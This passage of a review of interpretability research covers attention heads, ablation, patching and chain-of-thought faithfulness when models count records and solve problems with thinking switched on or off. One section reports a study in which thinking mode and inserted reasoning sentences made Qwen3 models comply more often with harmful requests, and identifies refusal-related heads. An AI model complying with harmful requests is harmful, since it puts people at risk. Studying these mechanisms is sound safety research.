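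Normalised attention entropy at the answer query fell over the same games, but the growing conversation alone could have caused this, because the measure divides entropy by a maximum that rises with text length. Thinking was off in every game, so the fall is also not evidence of how thinking affects attention.

Length could also explain the worse answers. In later games, the models had more practice and feedback but also more text to search through, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these factors. A comparison could replace the earlier games with unrelated text of the same length. If the answers got just as bad, the decline would be due to length and not to anything the models had picked up from playing.

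## Counting records in a long text: attention, ablation and patching

Xue and colleagues recorded attention without interfering with it, so they couldn't establish that the written counts caused the better answers. Shan and colleagues did interfere, using a task in which models count records scattered through a long text made up of essays by the investor Paul Graham. Each record is an inserted sentence such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86."

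The researchers varied the number of records from 1 to 20 and the length of the text from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. They compared thinking with direct answers in 12 models or pairs of related models. In the shortest texts, median accuracy without thinking fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

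Even with thinking, accuracy fell when many records were spread over a long text. We would expect this if each record is a separate chance to fail. A model that misses 1% of records would find all 20 records in a text only about 82% of the time.

Besides the switch, the two conditions differed in their prompts and sampling settings. The prompt for direct answers required a single line with the total, while the prompt for thinking required concise reasoning first.

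### Two retrieval scores

Most of the experiments on the models' internals used Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with texts of about 10,000 tokens. The researchers gave each attention head one score for direct answers and another for the chain of thought.

The *broad retrieval score* measures how much attention a head gives to the records at the answer query, and how widely it spreads that attention among them. Let mⱼ be the head's total weight on the tokens of record j, and let M be the sum of these weights over all N records. If H is the entropy of the shares mⱼ / M, then exp(H) is the effective number of records the head attends to, and the score is

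B = M × exp(H) / N

Suppose a text has four records. A head that gives each of them a weight of 0.1 has M = 0.4 and an effective number of 4, so it scores 0.4. A head that puts the whole 0.4 on one record has an effective number of 1 and scores 0.1. A head with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on two of the records scores about 0.18.

The *targeted retrieval score* is simpler. It is the head's total attention weight on the record that should come next, measured just before the model writes that item in its chain. If the model has listed the first two of the four records and a head gives the four weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.35 and 0, the score is 0.35. The head that spreads its attention evenly, with 0.1 on each record, would score 0.1.

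With thinking off, many heads attended to most of the records at once. In Qwen, the effective number of records attended to by the 32 heads with the highest broad scores averaged 81% of the total. Selecting heads by a score that increases with breadth makes a high figure likely, and individual heads still attended more to some positions than others.

With thinking on, heads attended to one record after another as the model listed them. In one example, just before the model wrote the third, fourth and fifth records, a head in layer 25 of Qwen placed 92%, 89% and 90% of its attention to records on the one about to be written.

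These two patterns come from different positions in the text, so they don't show that thinking changes what a head does at any one position. The contrast could come from the change in context, since a model that has just written the second record has a cue for finding the third that a model answering immediately lacks.

### Ablating the heads

Attention weights alone do not show influence, so Shan and colleagues ablated the high-scoring heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer.

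For direct answers, they ablated heads only at the answer query, in texts with one to five records. Ablating Qwen's top 32 heads changed its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads. Ablating Gemma's top six heads changed its answer by an average of 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

To test thinking, the researchers chose ten numbered lists per model and ablated the heads with the highest targeted scores from just before the last item until the end of the answer. Without ablation, Qwen named the last record correctly in all ten lists. With 128 of its 1,152 heads ablated, it was correct in four, compared with 90% of the time when random heads were ablated instead. Gemma fell from eight correct answers to none with six heads ablated, but was correct 73% of the time when the ablated heads were random. It depended heavily on one head in layer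 30, since ablating that head alone left only one correct answer.

Both models then got every final count wrong. This result is less specific to these heads, because random ablation also added final-count errors in 37% of Qwen's trials and 57% of Gemma's. Ablating only 64 of Qwen's heads gives a clearer contrast. All ten final counts were still wrong, compared with 13% for random heads, although the model named the next record correctly at least nine times out of ten. These heads must therefore do more for the count than find the next record. They might also help the model finish the list or read the total from it, since the ablation continued during both steps.

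The targeted heads also mattered in two related tasks: naming the record at a given place in the text, and counting only the records of one category. The researchers ranked the heads again for each task. Ablating Qwen's top 128 heads reduced its accuracy at naming the next record in its chain to 10.9% and 16.5%, compared with 98.1% and 91.3% when they ablated random heads. Ablating the broad heads had weaker and less consistent effects on direct answers, but the models already got so few of these right that their accuracy could not fall much.

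### Reading the running count from hidden states

A model that keeps count as it goes should have different hidden states after the third record and after the fourth. Shan and colleagues call hidden states that track the count *counter states*. To measure how distinct these states are, the researchers averaged them at each running count from 1 to 10, then assigned each new state to the count with the nearest average. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

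In the main comparison, this classifier was right 98% of the time for Qwen with thinking and 46% without. The 98% figure uses layer 31 states from the last token of each item in the chain, while the 46% figure uses layer 13 states from the last token of each record in the original text.

The 98% also comes from a favourable sample. The researchers picked 30 texts for which Qwen's chain was correct, complete and numbered in order. If an item begins with "7.", its hidden state may simply reflect the visible number.

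Across all the chains that could be divided into items, whatever their format and whether or not the answer was right, accuracy with thinking was 58.9% for Qwen and 71.8% for Gemma, compared with 46% and 40% without thinking. The advantage remains, but for Qwen it falls from 52 points to 13. Part of the remaining advantage could still come from visible numbers, or from position in the text, because later items have higher counts.

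The answer query allows a better comparison because it exists in both conditions. For Qwen, a classifier predicted the true total at the answer query 67% of the time without thinking and 100% with thinking. For Gemma, the figures were 58% and 70%. These classifiers should do better when the model has counted correctly, and with thinking, Qwen gave the right total for 97% of texts and Gemma for 70%. The improvement may therefore reflect better counting more than a different way of representing counts.

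Shan and colleagues suggest that broad retrieval accumulates noise as the number of records grows. Their measurements of direct answers only partly fit this explanation. Neighbouring totals were about eight times harder to separate at the high end of the range than at the low end, but this was mainly because their average states were closer together. The scatter around those averages fell in Qwen and rose only slightly in Gemma.

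The researchers also tried to steer direct answers by adding a vector meant to raise or lower the count at the last record, but this did not work reliably. Gemma's answers did not change, and when the vector should have raised Qwen's answers, most of those that changed went down.

### Moving the model's place in the list

The researchers had more success with counter states in the chain. They used unnumbered lists so that the model could not read its place from a numeral. Qwen wrote some of these without being told to, while Gemma needed instructions to start every line with "FOUND:".

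In each trial, the researchers copied the hidden states across one record, for example the sixth, onto the record before it at a single layer. The visible text still ended with the fifth record, so the model would normally write the sixth next. If the copied states determined the model's place in the list, it should skip to the seventh.

Qwen continued from the transplanted place in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma in 21 of 30. In the control, which copied an item's own states back onto it, this happened in 0 of 30 trials for Qwen and 2 of 30 for Gemma. After a successful jump, the following record was also correct in all 24 cases for Qwen and 20 of 21 for Gemma, without further patching.

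Copying states onto a later item made the models repeat the record they had just listed in 29 of 30 trials for Qwen and 22 for Gemma. Qwen then named the correct following record in only 5 of those 29 trials, perhaps because the repeated record prompted it to start again or recheck.

These precise jumps are strong evidence that hidden states in the chain guide what the model retrieves next. They are weaker evidence that the model uses a counter, because the copied states carry the record's content as well as its number. If the sixth record is about Lima, the model could search for the record after Lima without representing the number six. Copying only the last token or the last four tokens of an item worked less often, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

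Patching in states from a text with different cities could show whether the states carry the item's place in the list or only the city's name. If the states came from the sixth item of another list and the model then wrote the seventh record of its own text, they would have to contain something about the item's place, because the other list's sixth city does not appear in the model's text.

### Blanking the records or the chain

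To find where the final total comes from, the researchers replayed each finished chain and set the embeddings and the hidden states after every layer to zero, either at the records in the original text or across the whole chain. All tokens kept their positions.

Qwen gave the right total for 97% of 100 texts when nothing was blanked. Its accuracy stayed at 97% when the records were blanked but fell to 1% when the chain was blanked. Gemma's accuracy stayed at 70% when the records were blanked and fell to 15% when the chain was blanked.

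This is good evidence that the models use the text of the chain. Once the chain exists, they can answer without the original records but rarely without the chain itself. A direct count stored at the answer query was evidently not enough to replace it.

Some of the damage could come from the size of the blank, because the test did not include a comparison that blanked an equal length of irrelevant text. The test also removed the whole chain at once, so the total might depend on the list, its numbering or a closing statement of the result. Replaying the chain with one record added or removed would test more directly whether the answer changes to match the steps.

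### Listing records with thinking off

In the experiments described so far, the models listed records while in thinking mode. To separate the two, Shan and colleagues switched thinking off and told the models to write each record as a bullet point, without numbers, and then give the total. Qwen produced a complete list in the right order with the correct total for 297 of 300 texts, and Gemma did so for 229.

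The table compares these lists with the chains the models wrote in thinking mode. The first row refers to the classifier for the running count, and the second refers to forward transplants between items.

| Result | Qwen, thinking | Qwen, listing only | Gemma, thinking | Gemma, listing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running count classified correctly | 58.9% | 69.4% | 71.8% | 56.7% |
| Continued from transplanted place | 24 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
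| Correct total, nothing blank | 97% | 100% | 70% | 79% |
| Correct total, records blank | 97% | 91% | 70% | 62% |
| Correct total, written steps blank | 1% | 12% | 15% | 30% |

The transplant results are almost identical in both conditions, the researchers patched the same layers, and targeted retrieval appeared in both. In this task, thinking mode seems to help mainly by leading the model to write a list, which is evidence against a mode change as the explanation for the better answers.

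The blanking results do differ. With the records blanked, accuracy fell by 9 points for Qwen and 17 for Gemma after a bulleted list, but not at all after thinking. This might be a real difference in processing, or it could come from the text, because many of the thinking chains numbered their items, whereas a model that has written plain bullets still has to count them.

The written text differed between the two conditions, so the experiment can't rule out a mode change. To rule one out, the researchers would have to replay the same list with the switch on and off.

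### Small models trained from scratch

Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers with no thinking switch, each with four layers and eight heads per layer. The task was to count how often any of three target characters appeared among 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare. One model learned to give the total directly, and the other to list the matching characters first, without numbering them.

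The listing model reached 95% accuracy, compared with 21% for the direct model. Broad retrieval heads emerged in the direct model's first layer, and targeted ones emerged in the listing model's last layer. Ordinary training on next-token prediction can therefore produce targeted retrieval if the training text contains lists, though the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

The listing model relied on the input to write the list, and mostly on the list to give the total. Blanking the target characters in the input reduced its accuracy on the next list item from 96% to 21%. When the same characters were blanked only as the model gave its final answer, the total was still right 95% of the time, compared with 59% when the list was blanked instead. A control that blanked the same number of other characters makes general damage a less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy on the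 next item.

A classifier could read the running count from the listing model's hidden states only 15% to 34% of the time, depending on the layer, even though the model counted well. This result fits less well with counter states than other results do, and it means that accurate counting does not require clearly separated counter states.

The transplants were also less convincing in the small model. It continued from the transplanted place for at least one character in 45% of cases, compared with 6.7% when the researchers restored its own states and 29% when they added random changes of the same size. With only three possible target characters, a disrupted model will often write the expected one by chance. Qwen and Gemma are much less likely to name a particular city by chance, so this problem is probably smaller for them, but the researchers did not test random changes in those models.

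Earlier studies of small models had found similar components. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained two-layer transformers on tasks such as working out step by step whether the sum of a string of bits is odd or even. While the model wrote its result for item t, a head in the second layer attended to item t of the input, and removing this focus reduced accuracy to near random. The head therefore resembles a targeted retrieval head, although Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to the model's own earlier steps. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied how a model updates its state once it has the next input. Late feed-forward layers performed most of the update, and patching individual attention heads had little effect.

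### Why attention at the answer can stay the same

In the letter-counting study, thinking hardly changed how the answer query divided its attention among the letters, and the first and last still received more than the others. Shan and colleagues measured targeted retrieval during the chain, before the model reached its answer, so the two findings don't conflict.

Xue and colleagues also recorded attention during the chain in a few selected trials, and the two studies agree there. Attention moved from letter to letter as the models counted. In one trial with Gemma-4-E2B, it moved through the letters a second time when the model rechecked its count.

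The results for direct answers are harder to compare. Shan and colleagues found heads that attend to most of the records, but they selected heads partly for how broadly they attended. Xue and colleagues selected heads that attended strongly to the letters, however unevenly, and found attention concentrated on the ends of the sequence. Their letters also arrived in separate messages, with the last one just before the answer.

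The blanking test also fits the idea that the integration kernel's even weights come from the recount in the chain, since the model could get the total from a finished chain without the original records. Xue and colleagues did not run a comparable test on letters.

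## Thinking mode switched on and off in the same model

A mode change would mean that the same weights process the same text differently when thinking is on. Shan and colleagues found little sign of this when they had models list records with thinking off, but counting records is a simple task. Other researchers have compared the two modes on harder problems. Some looked at which attention heads the model depends on, and others at how far its hidden states move from one token to the next. In both cases the text also differed between modes, so any difference they found could come from the text or from the mode itself.

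### Finding the heads that matter

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become important when a model learns to reason. They traced circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for most of a particular behaviour.

To find a circuit, they give the model two versions of a prompt. For a reasoning model, the "clean" version ends with the opening of a chain of thought, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The "corrupted" version ends with the opening of an ordinary answer, such as "To determine the molecular". Copying activations between the two runs for one connection at a time would show how much each connection matters, but a model has far too many connections for this. Park and colleagues estimate the effect instead. For the connection from component u to a later component v, the score is

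score(u → v) = (z − z′) · (g₁ + … + gₘ) / m

Here z and z′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts. Each g is a gradient measuring how strongly the model's output responds to the input to v. The researchers compute it at m points on a straight path from the corrupted prompt's token vectors to the clean prompt's. If the output of u were a single number that differed by 2 between the prompts, and the gradients at three points were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, their average would be 0.2 and the score would be 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

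They keep the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, then remove the weaker of these. A head counts as active if any of its connections remain.

These scores depend on the contrast between the two openings. A head could therefore score highly by helping the model choose between "Okay, so" and "To determine", even if it contributes nothing to the mathematics. A head that does the same arithmetic after either opening would score close to zero, because its output hardly differs between the prompts.

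### More active heads with thinking off

Park and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-8B in both modes, using problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They found no heads that were active only with thinking on. The circuits for the two modes overlapped heavily, but the one for thinking off contained many additional heads. They suggest that thinking mode selects an efficient pathway, and that with thinking off the model compensates by using a broader and more redundant set of heads.

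The lack of dedicated thinking heads is evidence against the simplest kind of mode change, in which the switch activates components that are otherwise inactive. The claim about additional heads has weaker support because it rests on example circuits, not a count of heads across many problems. Park and colleagues also describe the heads in the thinking circuit as more densely connected. These two differences may partly reflect the same fact, because the method starts with 5,000 connections in each mode, and concentrating them on fewer heads means more connections per head.

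The circuit in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from a larger model's written solutions, also became larger and more complex when the researchers left out the marker that opens the chain of thought. This is only one example, but it suggests that a missing marker can make more heads appear active even when researchers are not switching the model between two modes.

To test what the additional heads do, the researchers chose 5 to 10 heads that appeared only in the thinking-off circuits and either set their outputs to zero (ablation) or halved them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500).

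| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Thinking off, heads ablated | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Thinking off, outputs halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

Ablation improved four of the five scores, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that some of the heads were redundant or overactive. The gain on each year's AIME exam was only two problems out of 30. These gains close only 11% to 13% of the gap between thinking off and thinking on, so the heads explain little of why the model does worse with thinking off.

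The on/off experiment also had no random-head ablation as a control, and other results in the same paper show why it needed one. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ablating the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Ablating heads from the original model's circuit had the same effect, and ablating heads chosen for their role in answering trivia questions raised the score to 50.0. If removing almost any group of heads can add ten points or more, a seven-point gain is weak evidence about the particular heads removed.

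*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a better control. The researchers ranked heads by how well their activations within the chain of thought distinguished steps containing words such as "Wait" from other steps. Altering the top 7% changed how many steps the model wrote, while altering the bottom 7% had little effect.

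Setting a head's output to zero is also a drastic intervention, because it removes both the part that changes with the input and the average output, which later layers may rely on. Park and colleagues tried replacing outputs with their averages in a smaller model. Ablating five reasoning heads this way lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five heads from the original model, so this gentler method could not separate the two groups. They therefore interpret their results only as evidence about turning a group of heads off completely.

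They also sampled up to 64 answers per AIME 2024 problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. With more samples, the intact model did slightly better than the ablated one, perhaps because the additional heads help it try different approaches. The ablated model was ahead when k was 1 or 2 on a second measure, success@k, which uses only the first k answers the model produced. If the answers are independent samples, their order carries no information, so success@k is a noisier estimate of the same probability.

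### Attention to the switch itself

In Qwen3 models, switching thinking off adds an empty chain of thought to the prompt, made up of an opening marker and a closing marker with only line breaks between them. Any attention head that attends to this added text will behave differently in the two modes.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found such heads while studying why reasoning makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They gave four Qwen3 models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses. Thinking mode increased the share of harmful responses in all four, for example from 15.4% to 22.9% in Qwen3-4B and from 7.6% to 23.1% in Qwen3-32B.

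The researchers then examined attention in Qwen3-4B just before it wrote its first token. With thinking on, head 16 in layer 10 attended mainly to the word "assistant", part of the template around the user's message. With thinking off, the same head attended mainly to the empty chain of thought. They found more heads that did this on harmful requests, mostly in the lower layers, and called them refusal attention heads. They suggest that attention to the empty chain makes the model rationalise less and refuse more.

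The shift in attention could have a simpler explanation. With thinking on, there is no empty chain, so the head has to attend to something else. A head that attends to the most recent template text, whatever the request, might produce the same two patterns.

Ablation gives better evidence that these heads matter. With thinking off, ablating them weakened the refusal signal in the model's hidden states at the empty chain more than ablating random heads did. Yan and colleagues used a probe to measure this signal, which is an internal correlate of refusal, so the test doesn't directly show an effect on how often the model refuses.

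This makes the results from *Thinking Sparks!* harder to interpret. Some of the heads that Park and colleagues found only with thinking off may have been attending to the empty chain. Those heads would be missing from the thinking circuit even if the model processed the mathematics the same way in both modes.

We can't exclude every head that attends to the switch, though, because any mode change has to start there. The information from the switch might only determine whether the model next writes a chain of thought or an answer. We count this as a mode change only if the information also changes how later layers process the numbers in the problem.

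The text of the chain may also matter. Yan and colleagues inserted short sentences at the start of the model's reasoning, such as one committing it to seek simple confirmation without re-evaluating its logic. These raised the rate of harmful responses by about ten percentage points on average across eight models, compared with control sentences that discouraged such shortcuts. Six of the eight have no thinking mode, so changing the text can change behaviour without switching modes. But the average change was close to zero in the two Qwen3 models, so the inserted sentences don't explain why thinking mode made those models less safe.

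### Attention and hidden states can change separately

A change in attention doesn't necessarily change what information a model carries forward. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of how chain-of-thought prompting affects gender bias, therefore measures attention heads and also probes hidden states. Earlier work it reviews found biased attention mainly in the middle and late layers, with strongly stereotyped patterns in only a few heads. Probes in that earlier work detected social bias most easily in the middle layers.

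Attention weights and probes measure different things. Suppose a prompt to reason step by step makes attention heads put less weight on the word "nurse" when the model chooses a pronoun. If a probe can still read a gender stereotype from the hidden states, the change in attention has not removed the bias from them. Only an intervention on the hidden states would show whether the bias still affects the answer.

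Prompting a model to reason step by step also differs from switching on its thinking mode. The prompt adds an instruction and usually a chain of thought to the context, so a shift in attention could again be due to the changed context.

### How far hidden states move

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) studies hidden states instead of heads. Its measure, StALT, summarises how much a model's hidden states differ between adjacent tokens, giving most weight to the layers that change the hidden state most.

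Let h(i, ℓ) again be a hidden state after layer ℓ, with i now counting only the tokens the model writes, and let ‖ ‖ be the length of a vector. The calculation starts with two distances:

m(i, ℓ) = ‖h(i, ℓ) − h(i−1, ℓ)‖

c(i, ℓ) = ‖h(i, ℓ) − h(i, ℓ−1)‖

The first, m, is how far the hidden state at one layer moves from the previous token to this one. The second, c, is how much a layer changes the hidden state at a single token. The values of c determine the weight of each layer:

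w(i, ℓ) = exp(c(i, ℓ)) / Σₖ exp(c(i, k))

The weights at each token sum to 1. StALT is the weighted movement, averaged over all T tokens except the first:

StALT = 1/(T − 1) × Σᵢ Σ_ℓ w(i, ℓ) × m(i, ℓ)

The exponential makes the weighting very uneven. Suppose a model has three layers that change the hidden state by 1, 2 and 5. Their weights are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. If the hidden states at these layers moved by 4, 6 and 10 since the previous token, the weighted movement is 9.7, almost all of it from the third layer.

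This seems to happen in real models too. Furuya and Tanimura tested a version of StALT that uses only the layer with the largest change at each token. For Qwen3-4B, it predicted correct answers on MATH-500 as well as the standard version did, to four decimal places, so in practice StALT probably measures movement at a single layer for each token. Hidden states tend to get longer towards the top of a model, so this may often be a late layer, where the hidden state largely determines the next token. If so, StALT would partly measure how varied the text is.

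The researchers designed StALT after noticing that hidden states moved more when reasoning models answered correctly. They measured how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher StALT value than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, StALT had an AUROC of 0.84 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.69 on MATH-500. It separated answers less well in models not trained for long reasoning, and in subjects that depend more on knowledge, such as history and law.

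Answer length predicted correctness about as well as StALT, scoring 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.71 on MATH-500, since shorter answers were more often correct. The researchers therefore grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers by length. Within these groups, StALT still helped predict which answers were correct, so it is not just a substitute for length.

### Comparing the base model with both modes

If StALT reflects reasoning, it should rise when a model reasons more. Furuya and Tanimura tested this on 472 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base, which lacks the later training in reasoning and following instructions, then Qwen3-4B with thinking off, and finally Qwen3-4B with thinking on. StALT and accuracy both rose at each step. Answers were only slightly longer with thinking off than from the base model, but much longer with thinking on.

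The first step compares two models with different weights, so it can't show a mode change. Training could also make all the hidden-state vectors longer, which would increase the distances between them even if the pattern of movement stayed the same.

A measure based on the angle between hidden states would avoid this problem. Furuya and Tanimura tried one and concluded that direction carries less of the signal than distance, since the angle-based scores were often below chance. On GSM8K, for example, the measure scored 0.17 for Qwen3-4B, where chance is 0.5. But reversing the ranking turns 0.17 into 0.83, almost the same as StALT's 0.84, so direction seems to predict correct answers about as well as distance in this case.

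Only the second step, from thinking off to thinking on, keeps the weights the same. The prompt included the instruction to "reason step by step" in both modes, so the model still wrote out steps with thinking off, as with the lists that Shan and colleagues requested. The comparison is therefore between an ordinary worked solution and a longer chain of thought followed by a solution.

The length check doesn't show whether the switch caused this rise, because it compared correct and wrong answers of similar length within thinking mode, while texts written with thinking on and off differ greatly in length. StALT is an average per token, so a longer text doesn't automatically increase it, but may contain a different mix of calculations, explanations and corrections.

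Comparing only the final solutions, which the model writes in both modes, would reduce this problem. With thinking on, however, the solution follows a long chain of thought that the model can attend to, so a difference between the modes could still come from the change in context.

### Supplied solutions and changing groups

Furuya and Tanimura also tried to reduce how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do by giving it solutions to the same mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Each prompt contained either no solution, the first half of the reasoning, all of the reasoning, or all of the reasoning plus the answer. As they supplied more of the solution, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose and it wrote much less.

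StALT fell as the model received more of the solution, both for correct answers and for wrong ones. This is consistent with the idea that StALT tracks reasoning, since a model with a complete solution has little left to work out. The average across all answers also fell when the model received half of the reasoning, but it returned almost to its original level when the model received all of it.

An overall average can rise while the average within each group falls, if the group with the higher average becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose StALT falls from 10 to 9.8 for correct answers and from 8 to 7.8 for wrong ones, while the share of correct answers grows from 50% to 75%. The overall average then rises from 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.0 to 0.75 × 9.8 + 0.25 × 7.8 = 9.3.

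Furuya and Tanimura use this composition effect to explain why average StALT recovered, and conclude that supplied reasoning replaces internal computation. But separating the answers by correctness creates another difficulty, because supplying a solution moves some problems from the group answered incorrectly to the group answered correctly.

Suppose a model answers four problems, two correctly with a StALT of 10 each, and two wrongly with StALTs of 9 and 7. StALT then averages 10 for correct answers and 8 for wrong ones. Now suppose the model is given a solution and correctly answers the problem with a StALT of 9, but its hidden states move exactly as far as before on every problem, so no StALT value changes. The average for correct answers falls to 9.7, and the average for wrong answers falls to 7.

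The overall average in this example stays at 9. The result with complete solutions was similar, in that both groups fell but the overall average stayed close to its original level. Regrouping alone can't explain the lower overall average with half of the reasoning, so the supplied text probably did reduce StALT in that condition. Comparing each problem with itself across the four conditions would avoid both issues.

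The same issue affects the comparison between modes. Thinking raised accuracy on these problems, and correct answers tended to have higher StALT, so some of the rise in StALT with thinking on could come from the larger share of correct answers. For example, if correct answers still averaged 10 and incorrect answers 8, but the share of correct answers grew from 50% to 75%, the overall average would rise from 9.0 to 9.5.

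### Training on the solutions

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and tested it on the same problems during training. Accuracy improved slightly while StALT fell steadily. The composition effect can't explain the drop, because a growing share of correct answers should have raised the average. The answers also became shorter, though more gradually.

Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the model came to rely more on memorised patterns and less on computation. This is plausible, because the model was trained on the exact solutions to its test problems. But it also learned to write more like DeepSeek-R1, and a change in style could alter the distances between neighbouring hidden states. After this training, StALT fell both on the problems the model had trained on, where its answers improved, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science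 questions, where they got worse.

### An exception on science questions

The comparison between modes also differed on GPQA-Diamond. StALT was highest with thinking off, even though those answers were the shortest. Turning thinking on raised accuracy substantially and nearly tripled the length of the text, but lowered StALT to the base model's level.

The composition effect probably doesn't explain this result either. With thinking on, correct answers tended to have higher StALT on this test, so having more of them should have raised the average.

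Furuya and Tanimura propose that the longer text produced with thinking on mixes reasoning with recalled facts and comparisons of the answer options. If hidden states change less during recall, the recall tokens would lower the average change per token. With thinking off, the model might reason in fewer tokens, with a larger change at each one.

They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it makes StALT harder to interpret because a rise with thinking on would count as more reasoning, and a fall as the same reasoning diluted by other text. To test the explanation, researchers could first label the recall and calculation passages, then check whether hidden states move less during recall and whether the difference is large enough to explain the fall.

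The explanation also works only if StALT depends on what kind of text the model is writing. That dependence could equally explain the rise on mathematics problems. Thinking mode may lead the model to write more calculations, and hidden states may move further between tokens in a calculation than between tokens in a written explanation.

Different tokens produce different hidden states even if the model processes them the same way. Furuya and Tanimura leave the initial token vectors out of StALT because distances between them mostly reflect which tokens the text contains. But every later layer builds on those vectors, so the choice of tokens still affects the distances StALT includes.

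Their results therefore show that Qwen3-4B's hidden states move differently when it writes in different modes, but not whether the switch changes how it processes the same text. The researchers were already feeding the model's saved answers back through it to record its hidden states, so replaying the same text in both modes would have needed little extra work.

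## Replacing the reasoning text: filler, errors and altered steps

A chain of thought gives a model extra positions at which to compute, a longer context, and specific content in the form of words and numbers. Switching thinking mode on adds all three at once, but researchers can separate them by replacing the text. A row of dots after the question keeps the extra positions and the length but removes the content. The same dots before the question add only length, because positions there can't attend to the question. Changing one digit of the chain alters only that piece of content.

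### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments that later researchers still build on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model questions from eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

In the truncation test, the model answered from shortened versions of each chain, cut after each sentence in turn. The summary measure is roughly the share of these answers that differ from the answer after the full chain, averaged over all the cuts. It was 0.44 for algebra word problems (AQuA) and 0.02 for easy science questions (ARC Easy).

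The measure could not have been much higher on the science questions. The model got 96% of them right both with and without a chain, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions. The model clearly didn't need its chain for these questions, but it may still have used it. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the measure was 0.26 even though the chain improved accuracy by only one point, so the chain must have changed many answers, for the worse almost as often as for the better.

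In a test of mistakes, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the original model continued from there. The answer changed more often than after truncation, with scores of 0.52 for algebra and 0.07 for easy science questions.

One example shows how multiple choice can distort this test. In the problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the chain contained 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. If it had chosen the nearest option, which was the original answer of 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, although the model had followed the error.

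Lanham and colleagues tested filler by replacing the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the tests, and it fell slightly on two. Paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. For this model, the benefit therefore came from the chain's content, not from the extra token positions or the exact wording.

### Training a model to use dots

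Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether transformers are unable to use filler or just hadn't learned to. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short strings of digits and has to say whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), and so do the second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

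Dots can help with this puzzle because the work splits into parts that don't need each other's results. At each dot, the model can add one pair of strings in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. At the answer position, the model then checks whether it found a match at any dot.

With 12 strings, the model was always right when it had dots. Without dots, it was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On a second puzzle, accuracy was 94% with dots, 95% with a written chain of thought and 79% with neither.

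The model learned to use the dots only with special training. Half of its training examples listed the sum of every pair, demonstrating a method that the model could carry out in parallel using the dots. When it was trained on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, it also failed to learn to use the dots from examples in which each step depended on the previous result.

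Much human reasoning depends on earlier results in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected integer addition to be too simple for filler to help large models. Later work suggests that training can overcome the first problem. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, reports that models can learn to use fixed blocks of filler as a workspace.

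### Whether current models gain from filler

Some large models now gain from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and included five worked examples with the same kind of filler. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

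| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

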